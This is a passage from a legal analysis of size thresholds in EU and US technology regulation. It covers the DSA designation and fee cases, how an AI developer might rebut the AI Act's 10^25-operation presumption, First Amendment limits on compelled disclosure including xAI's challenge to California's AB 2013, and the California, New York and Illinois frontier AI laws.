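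On September 3, 2025, the General Court sided with the Commission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). Users count toward the threshold if the site has shown them information from an outside seller, whether or not they buy anything. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen such information, so the Commission could assume that all of them had. For some products, Zalando's design made it impossible to tell, because the page looked the same whoever was selling and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size.

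This probably overstated the number of people who saw outside sellers' listings, but it puts the burden of missing data on the company that designed the system and could have collected the data. The opposite rule would let a platform benefit from not knowing who uses it.

Zalando also argued that the DSA breached legal certainty, the principle that a rule must be clear enough for people to know what it requires of them. The court rejected that claim and Zalando's claims about equal treatment and proportionality. Zalando told Courthouse News that its "highly curated business model" posed no systemic risk, and it asked for clearer definitions. It has appealed to the Court of Justice.

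Technius, the Cyprus-based operator of the pornographic streaming site Stripchat, told the Commission that the site had 31.8 million monthly users. It had left out "bounce" visits, in which people leave the site almost at once. The Commission thought this made the figure artificially low, put the true number at about 62 million and designated Stripchat in December 2023. Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* reports that the General Court accepted the Commission's method. That is consistent with the Zalando ruling, since somebody who leaves a page quickly has still seen it.

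Technius and the Commission disagreed about who had chosen the data. Technius said the Commission had selected figures from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, and so had to justify how Similarweb produced them. The Commission replied that Technius had decided to rely on them, according to the *Statement in Intervention* (2024) filed by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that supported the Commission. Technius also complained about legal uncertainty, unequal treatment, inadequate reasons and the lack of a proper hearing. *Il Tribunale UE conferma* (Baldari, 2026) reports that the General Court dismissed the whole action on October 14, 2026.

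By then Stripchat was no longer on the list. Brandstätter (2025) reported from the hearing that the Commission had revoked the designation earlier that year, and that Technius argued that new user data showed Stripchat should never have been on it. Technius still had something at stake, partly because platforms on the list pay supervisory fees. In February 2026 it brought another case, seeking to annul a fee the Commission had set the previous November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat* (2026). A company has two months and ten days to appeal a General Court judgment, so in early December Technius could still take its designation case to the Court of Justice.

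### Whether a single number is fair

Amazon had itself published a user count above 45 million and accepted that its store met the DSA's test. It argued that the test was unlawful for online marketplaces because it violated the freedom to conduct a business, equal treatment and three other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Commission tried to block this argument at the outset by saying that Amazon was really attacking the duties, which were not the legal basis for the designation. The EU General Court rejected that objection in *Judgment of the General Court* (November 19, 2025). Amazon was challenging the provision that set the threshold, and the court was willing to consider the burden that the threshold triggers. Apple was less successful in 2026 when it tried to use its gatekeeper case to attack one particular duty. A company that objects to the consequences of a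 threshold therefore has a better chance if it argues that those consequences make the threshold unlawful.

Amazon gained little from having its argument heard, because the judges reviewed the duties leniently. They agreed that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, since complying can be expensive and require complex technical changes. But they applied the "manifestly inappropriate" test that EU courts use for broad legislative choices, so Amazon could not win merely by showing that a milder rule was possible.

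Amazon proposed milder rules, including a presumption that companies could try to rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act, and qualitative criteria, as in EU telecoms law. The judges answered that the Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the Digital Services Act and had rejected them because deciding case by case would be slower, more expensive and less certain. Neither Amazon nor the trade association supporting it disputed the extra time and cost, and the court treated speed as a sufficient reason for a less flexible rule.

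On equal treatment, Amazon made several comparisons:

- It said that marketplaces do not create the same risks as social networks and should not have the same duties. The judges pointed out that Amazon's own advertising rules banned political, defamatory and deceptive content, which suggested that such content could appear there.
- It said that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces. The court replied that a large marketplace exposes more people when something goes wrong, and that effective checks in the past do not rule out failures later.
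- It said that a platform confined to one country could reach much of that country's population and still fall below 45 million. The judges thought such a platform was less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole.
- It compared itself with retailers that sell only their own goods. The court found that retailers know what is on their websites, whereas a marketplace may spread illegal content without knowing it and without being liable.

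The last answer is the most convincing because it identifies a difference in how the two businesses work. The answer about small marketplaces is weaker. If small sites do carry more illegal goods per user, a size threshold directs the strictest supervision at the better-run companies. The court's reasoning works only if the legislature may give more weight to the total number of people exposed than to how risky each site is. EU law probably allows this, since a distinction in this kind of case breaches equal treatment only if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate.

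That standard is close to American rational-basis review, except that the judges relied on the reasons the legislature had given. They also found Amazon's evidence weak. The company gave no estimate of the cost of its technical changes, and part of its economic study relied on work from 1953 that might not apply to online platforms.

Amazon had to comply while the case was pending. A judge had delayed its duty to publish the advertising archive at Amazon's request, but the Court of Justice overturned the delay in March 2024. According to Peers, Amazon's appeal, the Commission's cross-appeal and Zalando's appeal were all pending in mid-October 2026.

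### A method in the wrong kind of document

The Commission's one setback concerned how it had adopted its method for counting users. Very large platforms pay an annual supervision fee that depends on their number of users. To set the 2023 fees, the Commission used data from the analytics companies Similarweb and SensorTower, and it attached its method to the decision it sent to each platform. Meta and TikTok challenged these decisions.

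On September 10, 2025, the General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions. The DSA requires the Commission to set the fee method in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Commission had instead set it in implementing decisions, which apply existing rules to particular companies. According to the CJEU's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the judges considered the method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission had to use the more demanding delegated-act procedure. They accepted that it could use a common method for all platforms.

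Meta and TikTok got no money back for the time being. The court found no error in their obligation to pay, and it kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final while the Commission corrected the procedure. A Commission spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that the ruling required "a purely formal correction".

The defect mattered because the delegated-act procedure gives elected bodies a chance to object to a rule that affects every platform. But it does not necessarily undermine the designations, because the DSA requires a delegated act for the fee method and only allows one for the method of counting users when the Commission decides whom to designate. Zalando and Technius lost even though the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on counting users.

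### The AI Act's number

The AI Act covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. All developers of these models have some duties, such as writing technical documentation. Article 51 singles out models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's threshold for frontier developers is ten times higher.

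Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

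The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model meets one of the criteria, high impact on the EU market, once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it.

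| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | Monthly users in the EU, at least 45 million | Operations used in training, more than 10^25 |
| How the duties start | The Commission designates the service | Automatically, when the model crosses the threshold |
| Room to argue | Over the count, or whether the law covers the service | Also over whether the model poses systemic risk |
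| Below the number | No designation | The Commission may designate the model |
| Ways out | A year below the number | A successful rebuttal, reassessment after designation, or a change in the threshold |

The class is open in both laws, but leaving it works differently. Stripchat left the DSA's list after losing users. The computation used to train a model never decreases, so it cannot fall back below the AI Act's threshold. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer with new reasons can ask for reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model. However, this right covers only designations under Annex XIII, and the article provides no similar right for a developer above 10^25 whose rebuttal has failed.

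Such a developer might instead hope for a higher threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the number by delegated act when necessary, for example because better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less computation. Such improvements could give the Commission a reason to raise the number if 10^25 operations now produce a model far behind the best, or to lower it or rely more on Annex XIII if less computation is enough to produce a dangerous model.

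### Signatures, fines and the 2026 amendments

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that sets out ways to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. Signing is a way to show compliance and does not affect whether a model is above the threshold. Notifications go to the Commission, but Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

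The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

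In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, shows no change to the notification and rebuttal procedure.

### A model just above 10^25

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and a rival trains one with 7 × 10^24, and the models get the same scores on standard tests. The rival has no systemic-risk duties, and the developer wants to be free of them too.

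A developer's simplest argument would be that its model is below the threshold, perhaps because some of the computation went into experiments that did not improve the final model. The platform cases suggest that it would need good records to prove this. Zalando could not separate one group of users from another, so the Commission counted everyone. Technius left out a category of visits, and the court accepted a count twice as high. A developer that cannot show which computation contributed to the model risks having all of it counted.

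One weakness in the Commission's position is that it explained how to count training compute in guidelines, which are not binding law. A court would probably accept the guidelines if they merely interpret the Act's words. But if they in effect moved the threshold, the developer could cite the fee rulings, because the AI Act requires a delegated act to change the number. Even then, Meta and TikTok's experience suggests that the developer might win on procedure and still have to comply.

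If the compute count stands, the developer has to rebut the presumption. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so the developer should show how far its own model falls behind them. Comparing it with the rival's model is a poor way to do this, because equal scores show only that the rival trained its model more efficiently. If both models are close to the best in the world, the Commission should consider designating the rival as well.

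A model would have to be far behind the frontier to count as an exception. Microsoft's Edge was far enough behind Chrome to escape a gatekeeper designation, but TikTok was not far enough behind Facebook. Market position does not translate directly into test scores, but a model slightly behind the frontier will probably not qualify.

The developer must also tie the gap to the model's "specific characteristics". A general complaint that computation is a poor measure of capability would apply to every model. The developer would do better to explain why this training run produced so little capability, for instance because much of the computation went into processing video and did not make the model better at reasoning or programming. It should include tests of the abilities that worry regulators, such as helping with cyberattacks. The tests must be thorough, because a low score may mean only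 that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. The developer should leave out its good safety record, high compliance costs and worse behavior by smaller competitors, because these points did not help Amazon in its case and have little bearing on how capable a model is.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it *will* cross the threshold, which can happen when it plans the training run. Under Article 52, it presents its arguments with the notification. This timing is a serious difficulty because the model may not exist yet, so nobody can test it. ByteDance's late market-share figure shows the danger of waiting. An AI developer should therefore say in its notification what it expects the model to be able to do, promise test results and send them as soon as it has them. It is unclear whether the Commission has to consider the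 later evidence, but refusing would be hard to defend because the developer could not have provided it earlier.

### What the Commission would have to answer

The lenient review in Amazon's case covered a choice by the legislature. Courts would look more closely at a Commission decision about one model's characteristics, and the Commission would have to give reasons for it. It could not just repeat that the model is above 10^25, since that would make the rebuttal pointless. If the developer submits test results showing a large gap, the Commission should explain why they are unreliable or why the model is dangerous anyway. The Marketplace annulment shows the risk of giving incomplete or partly hypothetical reasons.

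The Commission could answer the developer by running its own tests, or by showing that the model becomes much more capable when it has access to other software. It could also point to a large number of business users, but wide use alone is a weaker reason because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Giving more than one sufficient reason would protect the decision if a court rejected one of them, as happened with TikTok.

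The standard of proof for rebutting the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk is uncertain. In ByteDance's case the General Court required a "high degree of plausibility", partly because the Digital Markets Act uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". The AI Act uses "exceptionally" but not "manifestly", so a developer could argue that its burden is lighter. The Commission would reply that Article 52 requires the developer to *demonstrate* that there is no systemic risk, which is more than casting doubt on a presumption. The Commission has the better textual argument on what the developer must finally prove, but the absence of "manifestly" should help the developer get its evidence fully examined. The Court of Justice's ruling on ByteDance may influence both points.

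The developer could also argue that exempting the rival is unequal treatment. On the reasoning in Amazon's case, a court would probably uphold the threshold as a workable dividing line, especially as the Commission can designate models below it. A reasonable counterargument is that user numbers directly measure how many people a platform could harm, while training compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do and becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. But that is mainly a reason to take rebuttals seriously and to update the threshold, and the AI Act provides for both.

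A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on its duties automatically, so at first there is no decision for it to challenge in an action for annulment. If it submitted a rebuttal, the Commission would have to accept its arguments or reject them in a decision that the developer could challenge in court. The General Court ruled on Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat between 28 and 34 months after the Commission designated them, so a developer whose rebuttal failed in August 2025 could not expect a judgment much before 2028. Article 52 does not suspend the duties while the Commission considers a rebuttal, and Amazon's experience suggests that a court would be reluctant to suspend them during a lawsuit. By the time of the judgment, the developer may well have replaced the model with one trained using far more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

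## Size thresholds and forced disclosure: the social media cases and xAI's suits

Amazon failed to persuade the EU General Court that a size threshold was unfair, and an ordinary American business would have an even harder time, because a US court would uphold the threshold if there were any conceivable reason for it. A company that publishes has a better chance. The US Supreme Court has more than once struck down a rule that applied only to the largest speakers, because such a rule gives officials a way to punish what those speakers say. The First Amendment also limits what a government can make a company say, and the state laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose information. A developer could therefore object to both the threshold and the disclosure requirements.

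### Taxes on the largest newspapers

In 1934, Louisiana, which Senator Huey Long then controlled, taxed the advertising income of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Thirteen papers were that large, and all but one had opposed Long. Long and the governor sent legislators a circular calling the measure "a tax on lying". The Supreme Court struck down the tax two years later.

Minnesota's tax on paper and ink had no such history, which makes *Minneapolis Star* (1983) the more useful precedent. The state exempted newspapers from its sales tax, but in 1971 it began taxing the paper and ink they used. Three years later it exempted the first $100,000 worth. Of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, 14 owed the tax in 1974, and the company that published the Minneapolis *Star* and *Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor found no sign that legislators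 wanted to hurt the company and held that it did not have to prove they did. She wrote that with so few papers paying, the tax began to look like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers".

In dissent, Justice William Rehnquist calculated that the company would have paid about three times as much under the ordinary sales tax. O'Connor answered that judges are poorly equipped to compare the burdens of different taxes, and that a state able to single out a few papers could threaten them with a heavier tax later. By this reasoning, even a mild rule can be dangerous if it covers only a few companies, because it gives the government leverage over them. An AI developer could make the same argument against a modest reporting duty that covers only five companies.

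*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) is the main precedent on the other side. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, but exempted most systems with 300 or fewer subscribers. Cable companies argued that the law deserved strict scrutiny because it burdened them and not other distributors of television. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because a special characteristic of cable explained the difference. The owner of the only cable running into a home could keep a broadcaster out of it. The Court also distinguished Minnesota's tax because the cable rules covered almost every system in the country. In 1997, after the government had built a fuller record, the Court upheld the rules by five votes to four.

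In its 2025 TikTok ruling, the Supreme Court also relied on a special characteristic to justify a rule for a single company. A law can therefore be upheld even if it covers only a few companies, but the legislature must explain what sets those companies apart other than what they publish.

### User thresholds in Florida and Texas

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop social media companies from removing posts, chiefly because conservatives believed the companies were biased against them. Florida's law covered platforms with at least 100 million monthly users worldwide or more than $100 million in annual revenue. It restricted the removal of political candidates and news organizations, and at first it exempted any company that owned a large theme park, which protected Disney. Texas set its threshold at 50 million monthly users in the United States and barred platforms from removing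 posts based on viewpoint. Texas legislators rejected an amendment that would have lowered the threshold to 25 million to cover smaller sites popular with conservatives, such as Parler and Gab.

Trial judges in both states took the thresholds as evidence of the legislatures' motives. Judge Robert Hinkle wrote that Florida was trying to rein in companies "deemed too large and too liberal". The appeals courts, which disagreed about nearly everything else in the cases, were less suspicious. The Eleventh Circuit blocked most of the Florida law in 2022, but it held that covering only the largest platforms did not by itself call for strict scrutiny of the whole law, because size might be a proxy for market power as easily as for political opinion. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law a few months later and accepted that the biggest platforms' dominance was a good reason to regulate only them.

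The Supreme Court set aside both decisions in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade association, had brought the suits with another industry group. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, faulted the lower courts for not considering all the services the laws might cover, such as direct messages and online marketplaces. She also wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders the posts in a feed, and that Texas could not justify interfering with those choices by wanting a different balance of views. The majority did not decide which level of scrutiny applies or rule on the user thresholds. What the appeals courts wrote about size is now persuasive rather than binding.

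Later NetChoice cases have depended more on what a law requires of platforms than on its size threshold. In December 2025 a federal judge in Louisiana permanently blocked a law that applied to platforms with at least five million account holders, because of the age checks and parental consent it required. A 2024 Florida law restricts accounts for children under 16. One of its criteria for covering a platform is that at least 10 percent of the platform's daily users under 16 spend two hours or more a day on it. This measures Florida's concern more directly than a total user count would. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to let the state enforce the law during the appeal, treating it as content-neutral and likely to survive intermediate scrutiny.

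A frontier AI law that burdened speech would fall somewhere between the Minnesota tax and the cable rules. Like the tax, it would reach only a handful of companies. But training compute is a rough measure of a model's capability, and that capability creates the danger, much as cable operators' control of the wires did. A revenue threshold is harder to defend this way, because a developer with $400 million in revenue could train the same model as one with $600 million. The state would argue that it is sparing smaller companies the cost of compliance, roughly as Minnesota argued about its smaller newspapers. That argument should work better for a safety law than it did for a tax on the press, especially if the smaller developers keep some duties.

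### Making a company state facts

How closely a court examines a size threshold depends partly on how it classifies the duties attached to that threshold. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards. Strict scrutiny is the default when a government dictates what someone must say. For *commercial speech*, roughly speech connected with a sale, courts use the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985).

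Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him, in part for not mentioning that those clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court agreed with the state on that point, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in keeping facts from customers. Under this ruling, a government may require disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" if they are reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. Courts have applied this test to nutrition and safety warnings and to country-of-origin labels on meat, and most disclosure laws judged under it are upheld.

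*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the test. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they were unlicensed, in some counties in as many as 13 languages. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the first notice was controversial and did not concern the centers' own services, and that the second imposed a heavy burden to address a problem the state had not shown to exist. The majority added that it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", which states will probably cite when defending AI laws.

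The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, has since blocked two of the state's reporting laws for technology companies. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that required social media companies with at least $100 million in revenue to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", not because of the revenue threshold. It suggested that a state could require companies to publish the content policies they already had. California settled in 2025 and dropped the reporting requirement.

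In the other case, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the law required online services to assess how their products might expose children to harmful material and how they would reduce the risk. The state kept these assessments confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give an opinion about which content was harmful. Having companies report to a regulator instead of the public will therefore not always avoid strict scrutiny.

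Courts have not made clear how much disagreement makes a fact "controversial." As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the Ninth Circuit in 2019 upheld a city's rule requiring retailers to warn customers about radiation from cell phones carried in a pocket. People dispute the danger, but the warning did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political fight. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in cooked food, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A warning about AI would face both political and scientific disagreement.

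### xAI and the training-data law

California's AB 2013 has become the first major test of these rules for AI. It applies to any developer, regardless of size, that offers a generative AI system to Californians, so size thresholds are not at issue in the case. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, whether any of it is copyrighted or contains personal information, and when the developer collected it.

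xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint described training datasets as trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its request for an injunction it made three claims, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* summarizes. Forced disclosure would take its property without compensation, the law compelled speech on the basis of content and viewpoint, and the wording was too vague to follow.

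Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the order. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. Someone who wants to use a model for medical questions might reasonably ask whether its developer trained it on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to push its models toward certain views, and quoted a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute tries to influence what a model produces.

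Bernal leaned toward finding the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, so he used the *Central Hudson* test instead. Under that test, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more disclosure than it needs to. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Because xAI challenged the law only as applied to itself, it could not rely on ambiguities that might affect other developers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

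xAI appealed, and its brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny. California replied in July that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Free-speech scholars have come out on the state's side, which is less odd than it sounds. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued for a relaxed standard because accurate information about products helps people make decisions, as Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains.

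The state's supporters also point out that xAI has already published its summary with no apparent harm to its business (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were also working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The lack of visible harm considerably weakens the trade-secret claim. It weakens the speech claim less, because being forced to say something can itself be a First Amendment injury.

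*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group supporting California, predicts that the state will probably win. The article's concern is the court's reasoning, because even an intermediate standard would give companies more grounds to challenge and delay other AI disclosure laws. xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. It lost its request for an injunction mainly because it had waited almost three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

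### The climate ruling

Nine days before the xAI argument, another Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about carbon emissions that is probably a better guide to AI developers' legal position than any AI ruling so far. It concerned two California laws that apply to companies doing business in the state. SB 253 covers those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and SB 261 covers those with more than $500 million. The court estimated that the laws reach about 1,971 and 2,675 companies respectively, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

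The panel was divided, and it sorted the duties by what each one made a company say:

- *A company's own emissions*, including those from the electricity it buys. The majority treated these reports as commercial speech and let them proceed. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal lower returns, and it credited studies that found emissions fell by 7 to 8 percent where companies had to report them.
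- *Emissions by suppliers and customers*. The majority applied strict scrutiny and found this duty likely unconstitutional, since the figures concern other people's conduct and companies would often have to estimate them.
- *Reports on climate-related financial risk*, which SB 261 required. The majority found the whole law likely unconstitutional because it made companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question".

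WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) adds that the business groups argued that California should have limited the emissions reports to publicly traded companies. The judges rejected that argument too. Under intermediate scrutiny, at least, a state seems to have some freedom in choosing which companies a law covers.

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes two kinds of judgment the majority objected to in the risk reports. Companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change ought to affect their business plans. The majority thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or limited emissions directly. The second suggestion is somewhat perverse. Supporters of AB 2013 call disclosure the "lightest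 touch" available to a legislature, and a court that strikes down a reporting requirement because the state could have regulated the activity itself steers the state toward the heavier option.

The ruling settles only which claims are likely to succeed, and the losing side could still ask the full court to rehear the case. While it stands, the judges deciding xAI's appeal would normally have to follow it. That should help California, because most of the twelve topics in AB 2013 concern facts about the developer's own work. xAI might have an argument about two of them. A developer that has scraped much of the internet may not know who owns all of it, much like a company that has to estimate its suppliers' emissions. Explaining how each dataset furthers the system's purpose also requires a little interpretation, though not of a politically divisive kind.

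### Facts and judgments in frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to write safety frameworks, among other things. A developer challenging such a law could argue that a framework is an opinion on a contested subject. Serious people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely it is and what would prevent it, so a state that requires a company to write about catastrophic risk chooses the topic and much of the vocabulary. The Ninth Circuit held something close to this about content moderation and climate risk. The states would answer that a framework describes how a company makes and tests its product, that the information is clearly useful to customers and the public, and that developers don't have to agree with the state.

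Each side is right about some of the duties.

| Duty | What the developer has to state | Closest ruling | Prospects in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a safety incident | Something that has happened | A company's own emissions | Good |
| Publish test results | What a test found | A company's own emissions | Good, if the state asks for results and not a verdict |
| Publish the existing safety framework | Its current policy | *X Corp.*, on existing policies | Fair, and worse the more the state dictates the contents |
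| Assess the risk of catastrophe | A prediction | The climate-risk reports | Poor, unless the state can satisfy strict scrutiny |

Incident reports are the safest disclosures to require because they resemble what airlines and drug companies already report to regulators. Deciding what counts as an incident still takes some judgment. The theft of a model's weights is a matter of fact, but whether a model "deceived" its developer may not be, so a definition based on observable events would be easier to defend.

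Much depends on how the legislature phrases a duty to disclose test results. A score on a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is factual, as are the test's date and who ran it. A law that also makes the developer declare whether the model is acceptably safe requires a conclusion. An order to carry out the test mostly regulates conduct, so a state could require testing and make developers disclose only the scores.

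The outcome is hardest to predict for the framework requirement. Requiring a company to post its existing safety policy looks like the part of the social media law that the Ninth Circuit was willing to accept, but requiring it to write a new policy that addresses the state's list of risks looks more like the part the court blocked. Several leading developers publish frameworks voluntarily, which shows that the burden is small, but under strict scrutiny a developer could cite this as proof that voluntary disclosure works.

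Risk assessments are the most vulnerable to challenge, though the comparison with climate reports is imperfect. SB 261 concerned how a changing climate might hurt the company, while an AI risk assessment concerns how the company's own product might harm other people, which is closer to what drug and chemical makers have long had to submit. If every compelled prediction about safety called for strict scrutiny, those older requirements would be at risk too, and the Supreme Court's remark about health and safety warnings suggests that it does not want that result. *NetChoice v. Bonta* is a problem for this argument because the assessments there also concerned a company's own product. California could respond that those reports were about harmful *content*, while a report on whether a model can help build a weapon does not judge anyone's speech. That distinction seems sound to me in principle,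 but no appeals court has yet adopted it for AI.

A state that puts all these duties in one statute also risks losing the valid ones if a court strikes down the others. The Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to the trial court to decide whether the unlawful part is *severable*, meaning whether the rest can survive without it. If it is not, WilmerHale warns, the valid requirement to report a company's own emissions could be struck down too. A frontier AI law could lose both its risk-assessment and incident-reporting rules in the same way if the incident reports depend on definitions in the risk-assessment chapter.

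## California, New York and Illinois: laws for developers above a computing and revenue threshold

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. All three laws cover companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put such laws into practice, reports that California's law came first and inspired the other two. None of the laws names a company, so an opponent in court would have to argue that the thresholds are indefensible or that the states lack the power to regulate this industry.

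### Two tiers in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A company is a *frontier developer* if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the computing threshold. The computing total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The company is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates also exceeded the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates matters because several AI labs belong to much richer groups.

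The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

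Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report it. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, but companies in the lower tier have to include little more than the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

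Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply and how they protect model weights from theft. In their transparency report for each new model, they must summarize the risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

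### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

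Illinois followed with SB 315. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and describes all of them as requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 53 and RAISE bind only model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have bound companies that rent out computing power.

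### How the revenue figure reached $500 million

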